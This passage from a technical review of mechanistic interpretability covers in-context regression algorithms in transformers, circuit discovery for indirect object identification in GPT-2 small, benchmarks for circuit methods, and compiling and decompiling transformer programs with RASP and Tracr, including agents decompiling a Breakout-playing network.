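where the columns of X are the example inputs. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions in which they vary most, which helps gradient descent converge. For a five-layer model, the team had to tune γ and the learning rate separately for each layer, ten settings in all. Standard softmax attention gave a looser match. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) still considers it unclear whether findings from simplified models apply to standard transformers.

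Akyürek and colleagues also used probes to look for intermediate values. The probes could recover Σyx, which is 8 in the one-variable example, from about layer 7, and the least-squares coefficients from about layer 12. They did worse on Σyx in a control model whose coefficients never changed. The order fits both gradient descent and ridge regression, which compute Σyx on the way to their coefficients, so it doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The team also didn't test whether the network used these values.

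*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) shows why that test matters, using a transformer that extracts a chosen digit of a number written in a chosen base. Its activations resembled the quotients in the textbook formula, but interventions showed that the part of the network producing the answer instead used earlier information about the digit's position.

### Evidence for second-order methods

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared a transformer's intermediate and final predictions with those of gradient descent and Newton's method. They trained a 12-layer transformer on the same problems that Garg and colleagues used. For each layer, they fitted a new output step to see what the network would predict if it stopped there, then found the number of gradient descent or Newton steps that gave the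 most similar errors.

A match at one layer would be weak evidence of which algorithm the network uses, since an estimate of 1.5 in the table above could be the third from Newton's method or the fourth from gradient descent. The pattern across layers is more informative. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer added about three Newton steps, while the number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps.

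The team then chose inputs that would separate the methods further, with 100 times as much variance in half of the directions as in the other half. Gradient descent is slow on such data because a learning rate low enough for the high-variance directions is too low for the others. It needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton steps. This is strong evidence that the transformer does not use plain gradient descent.

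The evidence is weaker for Newton's method in particular, because another second-order method, BFGS, showed a similar pattern. Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They also prove that a transformer can carry out k Newton steps with k + 8 layers. That construction would fit only four steps into 12 layers, so the trained network must work differently.

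Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, largely reconciled the two accounts for linear attention. They trained transformers to fill in missing parts of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case, and simplified the trained weights until each layer depended on only three numbers. The resulting rule reproduced the activations at every layer with an error below 0.0006, which is much better evidence than matching final predictions.

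For ordinary regression, the rule is GD++. Lutz and colleagues argue that it is closer to Newton's method, because each layer makes the spread of the inputs more even across directions. If the inputs have a spread of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, one layer with the settings used in the paper's proof changes these to about 6.7 and 1.0, and later layers bring them closer still. Whether to call this gradient descent is now mostly a question of naming, at least for these small models.

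### Models trained on text

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that all this evidence comes from transformers trained specifically on regression. They gave LLaMA-7B, an ordinary language model, up to eight examples in the prompt of tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples with gradient descent, then compared the two versions' ten most probable tokens.

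The outputs of the prompted and fine-tuned models differed more from each other than the prompted model's outputs did when the examples were reordered. Gradient descent on the average error gives the same result in any order, so the prompted model's sensitivity to order also counts against the idea that it learns from examples by gradient descent. Versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time do depend on order, but less than LLaMA did.

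These results are good evidence that learning from a prompt is not equivalent to fine-tuning the language model. They are weaker evidence about whether LLaMA runs gradient descent on some smaller model represented in its activations. Shen and colleagues tested only a few likely sets of weights as candidates for this smaller model, and acknowledge that they couldn't search them all. They also note that at LLaMA's size, the query and key matrices in the hand-built construction would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros, unlike LLaMA's own. This argument is less convincing, because matrices that perform the same computation in a different coordinate system could have few zeros.

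More recent evidence from language models is indirect. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, trained models with real gradient steps on the text they were processing. This reduced prediction error by 5 to 8 per cent in models with softmax attention, but by less than 1 per cent in models with many linear-attention layers. Saka concludes that the linear-attention layers already adapt to the text. They may, but the small gain doesn't show that they do so by gradient descent.

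### When the right algorithm is not on the list

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, dispute even the match with least squares, because it fails on prompts unlike those in training. Garg and colleagues had already found that their model coped well when the new input had different signs from the examples, but that tripling all the inputs raised its error from 0.0006 to 0.58, although least squares would have remained exact. Such failures show that the network doesn't compute least squares for every input, but it could still be running an algorithm that works only on a limited range of inputs. For example, the one-layer models that von Oswald and colleagues trained were performing gradient descent, and they also failed on large inputs.

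Transformers also differ from gradient descent in precision. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that the transformers' squared error levelled off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent's. The networks had trouble learning even to multiply numbers precisely.

The list of candidates may also omit the true algorithm. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, describe a softmax transformer whose improvement with depth matched neither gradient descent nor conjugate gradient, another standard method. They trained it with random rotations at every layer to stop it from relying on a particular coordinate system. Its attention weights had a simple structure that two numbers per layer could describe. A network rebuilt from those numbers gave nearly the same predictions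 (R² > 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match).

In this network, each layer mixes the examples together, using the same mixture C for inputs and outputs. If y = Xw, then Cy = CXw, so the coefficients don't change, but the problem can become easier to solve. The condition number, which measures how unevenly the examples constrain the coefficients, fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer. Lutz and colleagues developed this into a new algorithm, RAPID, that needs no neural network. It lowered the condition number of all 31 matrices they took from a public collection. They could not have found RAPID by comparing the transformer's outputs with those of known algorithms.

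## Circuit discovery without a named suspect: indirect object identification

Circuit discovery starts from a behaviour, so it needs no list of known algorithms. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small is a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

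Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The team made prompts from 15 templates by filling in random names, places and objects. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The team measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of prompts.

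### Working back from the output

Patching a head changes what it sends directly to the output, but it also changes what every later head receives. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these effects. To measure a head's direct effect on some destination, such as the output, they did the following:

1. They ran the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, such as Alice, Bob and Charlie, and saved all the activations.
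2. They ran the original prompt again with the head's output patched in from the changed prompt. They held every other head at its original value, so that no other head could react.
3. They saved what reached the destination in this run.
4. They ran the original prompt once more, changing only what reached the destination, and measured the logit difference.

Repeating this for every head showed which ones fed the output directly. The team then treated those heads as the new destination and worked backwards. The final circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads:

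| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" but lower its score |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
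| Previous token heads | 2 | Give the induction heads the information they match on |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm in three steps: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

Further experiments tested what each class does. The S-inhibition heads, for example, could be passing on the name "John" or the position of the first "John". The team patched in their outputs from prompts that reversed one or both of these signals. The resulting logit difference was roughly

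2.31p + 0.99t,

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t does the same for the name. Position therefore matters more. Reversing it alone should give −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99, so the model now preferred "John".

The induction heads contribute to this position signal. They usually help predict the word that followed the current word's last appearance, which here would be "went". In this circuit, their output instead helps locate the first "John", a role that the random-token test for induction heads would not have revealed.

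When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, replacing their outputs with averages from prompts with three unrelated names, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, the backup name movers, had started to do the same job. The team guesses that this comes from training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

### Testing the circuit

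F(C) is the average logit difference after knocking out every head outside a circuit C, and F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model. A circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). For the 26-head circuit, F(C) was 0.46 below F(M), so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out backup heads. Removing the heads they back up may then ruin the circuit but barely affect the model. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires

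|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. There are about 67 million such sets, so the team had to sample them. Random sets and whole classes gave small differences, but a search for bad cases found one of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not explain what was missing.

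The third criterion, minimality, requires every head to affect the circuit's performance, at least after some of the others are removed. Each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of the model's score.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's score. It matched the model more closely than the full circuit did, even though it was easier to show that it was incomplete. Someone comparing the two circuits on faithfulness alone would therefore have chosen the worse explanation.

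The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model rejects names that appear twice, then repeating "Mary" should make it less likely to choose "Mary". Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model favour the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this trick without the circuit, but the prediction still held on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

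### Removing connections automatically

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers, and whose edges carry the output of one node to another:

1. Start at the output and choose an edge that leads into it.
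2. Replace what the edge carries with its value from a changed prompt, and run the model.
3. Measure how far the predictions are from the original ones, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. If the divergence has grown by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Test the other edges into that node, then move back to earlier nodes.

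On indirect object identification, one ACDC run kept nine heads, all in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but missed the negative name movers. With a lower threshold, ACDC found them, but also kept heads that the earlier study had not described. If ACDC measures logit difference instead of KL divergence, it never finds the negative name movers, because removing them increases that difference. When either of two redundant heads is sufficient, ACDC can remove the first one it tests and keep the second, so the result depends on the order of testing.

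ACDC runs the model once for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a much faster method, edge attribution patching or EAP. If an edge carries e on the original prompt and e′ on the changed one, EAP estimates the effect of patching it as

(e′ − e) · ∂m/∂e,

where m is the measure of performance and ∂m/∂e is its gradient, the rate at which m changes as e changes. One backward pass, the same calculation that networks use in training, gives the gradients for all the edges at once. EAP then ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effects and keeps the top ones.

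The estimate assumes that m changes at a constant rate as e changes. Suppose m equals e up to 2 and stays at 2 for larger values. If e is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the changed one, patching lowers m by 2. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP predicts no change. A variant called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") averages the gradients at several points between the two values of e. The gradients at 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 are 0, 1 and 1, which average 2/3. Multiplying this by −3, the change in e, gives the correct change in m, −2.

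The costs for one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small are very different:

| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Path patching from all heads to one destination | up to 290 |
| ACDC on all 32,923 edges | up to about 33,000 |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG with five points | about 5 forward, 5 backward |

Syed and colleagues write that the computation ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. This seems to be a mistake, since ACDC tests each edge once and the number of edges grows at most with the square of the number of nodes.

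EAP's estimates can be poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the true patching effects. EAP still recovered hand-made circuits better than ACDC overall, and Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain. But agreement with a hand-made circuit isn't a very good test. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90 per cent of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness of 0 per cent.

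### Benchmarks and what they reward

To compare methods on equal terms, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It measures faithfulness as

f = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)),

where ∅ is the model with every component patched. A circuit that does as well as the model scores 1. The benchmark measures f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. The main score, CMD, is the area between the resulting curve and the line f = 1, so lower is better. Another score, CPR, is the area under the curve, and higher is better.

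The first three columns below give CMD for indirect object identification. The last column covers a model trained to use a known circuit and gives the probability that a method ranks a random edge inside the circuit above a random edge outside it.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
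| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The version of EAP-IG that varies the model's inputs did best on average across the benchmark's tasks. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran it on too few examples, since it was slow, and because testing edges separately doesn't predict the effect of changing many together.

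A competition later in 2025 brought small improvements, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). One team filtered out edges whose estimated effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. This gave a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.01 on Qwen, but 0.45 for Llama on multiple-choice questions, where EAP-IG had scored 0.14. Another team combined several methods and achieved the highest CPR, 2.43 on GPT-2, though this means the circuits typically did more than twice as well as the model they were supposed to explain.

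CMD penalises this overshooting but gives small circuits little weight. If a method's circuits recovered nothing until they included 5 per cent of the edges, and then matched the model perfectly, its CMD would be only 0.05. This may explain how EAP can score 0.03 on GPT-2 even though *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a faithfulness of only 0.07 for an EAP circuit with 5 per cent of the edges on ordinary two-person prompts.

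Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, give more weight to small circuits and add two tests. "Kill" measures how much of the behaviour disappears when one patches the circuit itself, and "net" subtracts the damage this does to other tasks. To deal with backup heads, they use a philosophical example about causation. Suzy's rock breaks a bottle, but without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. Her throw makes a difference only if we hold fixed that Billy's rock misses.

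GPT-2's name movers have the same problem. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored heads individually, the backups appeared more important, with an effect of 0.74 against the name movers' 0.14. When they held later heads at their original values, the backups' effect fell to 0.60 and the name movers' rose to 1.16. Their algorithm, JuntaLearner, patches sets of heads together and gradually favours the heads that appear in the most effective sets. It beat EAP-IG on both new tests across five tasks and three models, and the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of heads.

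Average performance can also hide whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) used 60,000 prompts for this task, and GPT-2 small got 640 wrong. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model on almost 99 per cent of the prompts without explaining any of its errors. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used models with known circuits and found that the worse of two circuits sometimes scored higher on faithfulness, even when both had the same size and came from the same method.

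### One task, several circuits

The circuit also depends on the prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits clustered by which name came first. The 26-head circuit, which averages over both orders, may combine two somewhat different mechanisms. Even with the same templates, EAP-IG can return noticeably different circuits for different random samples of prompts, although *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a more stable version of the method. Better estimates won't remove all of this variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that an edge's importance varied from prompt to prompt even with exact patching.

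The choice of metric and of replacement values can matter even more. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC ranked the edges of the hand-made circuit, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Metric | Values from a changed prompt | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.447 |

Zeros worked better for a compiled network that reverses lists, raising the score from 0.200 to a perfect 1. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies six such choices, including whether to patch nodes or edges and at which positions. No two of the earlier studies it compares made the same six, so a figure such as 87 per cent is meaningful only together with the procedure that produced it.

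Methods that perform similarly on a benchmark can also perform differently in other settings. On a copying task in four Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2 to 15 per cent.

### From parts to an algorithm, and back

Circuit discovery finds the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour. ACDC can show that head 9 in layer 9 is important, but not that the head copies names. Conmy and colleagues left that step to researchers, and Wang and colleagues needed attention patterns, weights and specially designed prompts to work out what the head does. Even "copies names" may be an incomplete description. Cao and colleagues broke the weights of another name mover into simpler pieces, and found one that lowered the scores of male names and raised those of female names. On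 a prompt about Mary and John where the right answer is "Mary", that piece would favour the right answer without copying "Mary" in particular.

AI agents might eventually supply the descriptions, but this circuit is now too well known to be a fair test of them. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 reproduced the published circuit from memory and wrongly attributed it to Anthropic.

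Signature search takes an algorithm and returns places that might implement it. Each match comes with a proposed explanation, but the search misses any algorithm that isn't in its library. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has a separate set of tests that also start from an algorithm. In one, the hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and researchers look for activations that hold the carry. Patching the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, into 17 + 25 should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1 8B, patching the best location gave the predicted answers 65 per cent of the time, so the hypothesis is at best partly right.

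Researchers can use the two approaches in sequence. Using path patching, Wang and colleagues found three heads that write the answer, which they called name movers, and proposed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. A head that does this should have a signature in its weights, with an OV matrix that turns each name into a higher score for the same name. The team tested this by passing names through the matrix and checking whether each came out among the five highest-scoring tokens. Names did so more than 95 per cent of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

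MAPS, the method Elhelo and Geva use to read heads through the vocabulary, can scan for the same property using only the weights. In GPT-2 small, it finds all three name movers. It also finds both negative name movers when it looks for names with the lowest scores instead of the highest. It can also scan models in which nobody has traced the circuit.

The last step is to return to path patching, because a match shows only that a head can copy names, and it may not do so in this task. The scan reduces the number of runs needed. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, and testing each one's direct effect on the output would take about 2,050 runs per pair of prompts. If the scan flagged 20 heads, testing only those would take 42 runs.

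The scan may also find heads that the original search missed. Half of the backup name movers behave much like ordinary ones, but patching heads one at a time can overlook them while the main name movers are working. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a missed head of another class, a fourth duplicate token head in GPT-2 small, found by inspecting attention patterns. But a scan for name copying would not have found the S-inhibition heads, whose role nobody had described until Wang and colleagues traced the circuit.

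## Translating networks back into programs

Nobody has a complete description of how GPT-2 chooses between Mary and John. If a new method returns a different circuit from the published one, the new circuit may be wrong, or it may include something that people missed. A fair test needs a network whose algorithm the tester already knows. Testers can get one by writing a program and compiling it into weights, just as cryptographic scanners were tested on binaries compiled from known source code. Jane Street's designers did this for MD5, but building networks one at a time is too slow for large-scale testing.

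### A small language for transformers

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed a programming language called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) and introduced it in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). It allows only operations that a transformer can carry out. Every program starts from two sequences, the tokens of the input and their positions (called indices), and has three main operations:

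- An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as an MLP layer does.
- "Select" compares every pair of positions and records which ones pass a test.
- "Aggregate" averages a value over the selected positions.

Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head, with select as the QK half and aggregate as the OV half. This short program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

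```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", it gives the following values:

| Position | Token | is_x | Positions selected | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives every variable its own place in the residual stream. For this program the stream has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. An MLP layer writes a 1 into is_x wherever the token is x. An attention head then does the rest, using a QK matrix with an entry for every pair of positions:

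| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From position 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From position 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| From position 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| From position 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Softmax turns the third row into three shares of almost exactly 1/3 and one of about 10⁻⁴⁴. The OV matrix copies is_x into the place for frac_prevs, so the head writes the average of 1, 0 and 0, which is 1/3. (Tracr also puts a special token at the start of the text, so that a head has somewhere to attend when the program selects nothing.)

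Anyone who knew Tracr's conventions could read the program directly from these matrices. Trained networks are much less tidy, so Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as a "minimum bar". They also tried to make their networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer numbers, while keeping all other weights fixed. The counting network still worked when compressed to six numbers per position.

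A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy after compression, but its method changed slightly. The original network stored each number's destination by setting one of several entries to 1, whereas the compressed network used the size of a single entry. The encoding changed even though training rewarded the compressed network for matching the original at every layer. A detector built to find the original encoding would have missed the new one.

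### Decompilers that learn from examples

A compiler can also supply training data for a network that translates weights back into programs. For the master's thesis *Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), William Baker generated hundreds of thousands of random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained a language-model architecture to predict each program from its compiled weights. Baker repeated the experiment with compressed networks, and with networks trained from random starting weights to imitate a compiled network at every layer.

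| Networks | Program tokens correct | Programs more than half correct | Programs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 73.04% | 95.4% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 66.38% | 87% | 0.3% |
| Trained to imitate | 60.18% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

The decompiler often made mistakes where Tracr had merged several operations into one MLP layer, reporting one operation where the program had two. It may have scored lower on the trained networks partly because it had less data. Baker could produce only 71,000 trained networks, compared with 900,000 compiled ones. But these trained networks were probably easier to decompile than ordinary ones, because they had to follow a compiled network's steps.

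Counting correct tokens can be too strict, because different programs can compute the same thing. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a decompiler on 533,000 compiled networks. On 1,000 new ones, it reproduced the exact program 26 per cent of the time and an equivalent program 73 per cent of the time. In one case, the two programs differed only in whether they took the absolute value of a number or changed negative numbers to zero, which made no difference because the number was a count. Their decompiler wrote one token at a time and could base each token on the earlier ones, while Baker's predicted the whole program at once. This may explain some of the gap in exact matches.

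The 73 per cent is less impressive than it seems, because different random programs often behave identically. When Thurnherr and Riesen ran 10,000 of their random programs on 1,000 inputs, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as at least one other program, although only about 5 per cent were duplicates. Their decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiled, and at that ratio the approach would be impractical for a large language model.

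Other work makes the trained network easier to translate. *Learning Transformer Programs* describes modified transformers that learn by ordinary gradient-based training and can then be converted automatically into readable programs. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, the MIPS method groups a recurrent network's internal states into a limited number of clusters. It then looks for short formulas that predict how the network moves between clusters, and writes them in Python.

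### Decompiling ordinary trained transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) decompiles small transformers of the same type as GPT-2, trained in the normal way. The method, which doesn't learn from examples, first rewrites the whole network, almost exactly, in a dialect of RASP called D-RASP.

Before the first layer, the residual stream at position j is the sum of an encoding tⱼ of the token and an encoding pⱼ of the position. The attention score from position i to position j therefore splits into four parts:

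(tᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ M (tⱼ + pⱼ) = tᵢᵀMtⱼ + tᵢᵀMpⱼ + pᵢᵀMtⱼ + pᵢᵀMpⱼ.

Each part of the network becomes a table whose rows and columns represent particular tokens or positions, so readers can understand it without having to interpret directions in the residual stream. This requires replacing the network's normalisation steps with fixed linear ones, which harms the performance of some networks more than others.

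These programs can become very long, because each layer multiplies the number of possible paths through the network. For two networks that had learned to find the most frequent letter in a string, the program had 56 lines with one layer of four heads and 16,201,616 lines with four such layers. Huang and colleagues shorten the program by removing lines that hardly affect the output, much as ACDC removes edges. They then replace the remaining tables, where possible, with simple operations such as "key equals query". Both programs shrank to the same three lines, which attend equally to every token to get each letter's share of the string and use the shares as scores.

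A network that copies strings without repeated tokens gave a program with one step that finds each token's predecessor and another that looks for a match. This is the induction algorithm, and the method found it without anyone suggesting it. Another network had learned which brackets can come next when brackets nest at most four deep. Its program opens a new bracket only if

(share of opening brackets) − (share of closing brackets) < 4 × (share of start tokens).

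Averaging gives shares rather than counts, but multiplying the rule through by the string's length converts the shares to counts. Since every string has exactly one start token, the rule then becomes "fewer than four brackets are open".

To check a program, the team ran it and the network on random inputs of up to 150 tokens, three times the longest input in training. An input counted as a match only if the two agreed at every position that mattered for the task, and at least 90 per cent of inputs had to match. The results depended strongly on whether the network itself could handle inputs longer than those in training. The table covers one network per task, the one that performed best on long inputs. The formal languages are sets of strings defined by simple rules, such as the bracket rule.

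| Tasks | Networks that handled long inputs | Decompiled | Networks that didn't | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Parity and binary addition were among the failures. This fits the idea, from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) and later work, that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. A network that relies on methods that work only for short inputs may contain no short program to recover.

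Choosing the best network for each task makes the method look more successful than it is. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random starting weights for each of eight tasks, and decompiled 56 of the 80. They succeeded with all ten networks for sorting but only one of the ten for counting from one number to another. The research group Neuroexplicit (2026) reports in a summary with the same title that networks that fail on longer inputs cannot be decompiled. This is slightly too strong, because at least three of the 56 decompiled networks fail on longer inputs.

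The same experiment shows an advantage of translation over circuit discovery. The ten networks that found the most frequent letter had seven different graphs after pruning, but all ten translated into the same program. A D-RASP program describes an operation without specifying which attention head performs it, and it applies to inputs of any length the network accepts.

### A Breakout player written by a language model

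In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a working neural network in a single reply, without running any code. One of its networks played a simplified version of Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the work at the Alan Turing Institute in London and tried to translate a similar network back into a program.

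The network takes a 10 × 10 grid with six kinds of object, which makes 600 inputs. Two layers of 32 units follow, then six outputs for the possible actions. Counting the biases, that comes to

601 × 32 + 33 × 32 + 33 × 6 = 20,486 weights.

Two agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other running Astra, worked on the network separately. Each had the network's weights and the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights in Python but were not allowed to run the network, or any single layer of it, or to simulate the game. Nothing prevented them from breaking these restrictions, but another agent checked afterwards and found that both had followed them. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four.

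Goworek and colleagues then ran the programs and the network on 49,189 game states, and both programs chose the same move as the network every time. Over 1,000 games, the programs and the network all averaged 502.9 points. The network ignores the bricks. The agents also gave the same explanation of how it plays: two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where the ball will land, and the next layer moves the paddle towards that column.

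Two other results make it very unlikely that the agents, who knew the rules, simply wrote a sensible Breakout player that happened to agree with the network. The same agents decompiled weaker networks, including one by Claude Opus 4.5 that scored about 1 point, and their programs reproduced the bad moves as well as the good ones. They also succeeded with Astra's network when told nothing about the game.

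The task was feasible because there was so little to read. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights were non-zero, and only six of the 32 units in the first layer were in use. A network of the same shape trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights to raise the score, looks very different:

| | Written by Astra | Written by Opus 5.5 | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights in use | 4% | 6% | nearly all |
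| Median size | 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
| Largest | 1,000 | 108 | below 9 |

Large weights can make a unit behave like a switch. Suppose a unit applies the function tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. An input of 0.08 gives an output of about 0.08, and small changes in the input change the output slightly. But inputs of 200 and −200 give almost exactly 1 and −1, so an if-statement can replace a unit whose inputs are always this large. The units that choose the move in Astra's network have weights of 200 to 1,000 and always switch fully on or off. The corresponding weights in Opus 5.5's network are only about 3, and the agents' rules for that network were exact only for boards that can occur in a real game.

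### From compiled networks to trained ones

Goworek and colleagues report decompiling only networks that language models had written, so their perfect score doesn't show that the agents could decompile the trained player. Results on compiled networks can even be misleading about trained ones. ACDC worked best on the compiled list-reversing network when it replaced activations with zeros, but that wasn't true on GPT-2, so tuning it on compiled networks would have led to the wrong setting for GPT-2.

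Training may also produce a different algorithm from the one a programmer would write. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns in their RASP programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks, and found only a partial match for reversing a string. Some tasks may have no short program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write networks that recognise handwritten digits, and these averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82 per cent, and a trained network of the same shape as Astra's reached 96.7 per cent. The trained network had probably not learned a few rules that Astra could have written down.

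The best evidence on the other side comes from Huang and colleagues, who recovered short programs for 17 of 28 tasks from networks that nobody had designed to contain them. These were small networks trained on one task each, and most of the tasks suited RASP. Even then, high accuracy did not guarantee that a network could be decompiled. Six networks were almost perfect on inputs of the length used in training but poor on longer ones. The team could decompile three of them when the programs only had to match the networks on the shorter inputs. For the other three, making the normalisation linear reduced the match to almost nothing.

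A decompiler's success on compiled networks shows that it can recover a short program when the weights contain one in a clean form. It doesn't show how often trained networks contain one, and for language models that question is wide open. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, but suggest that it might contain small programs for particular tasks, like the one induction heads carry out. They have not tried their method on a language model, and it would need changes first, because it assumes GPT-2's way of encoding positions and most newer models use others.

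## Language models that read raw weights

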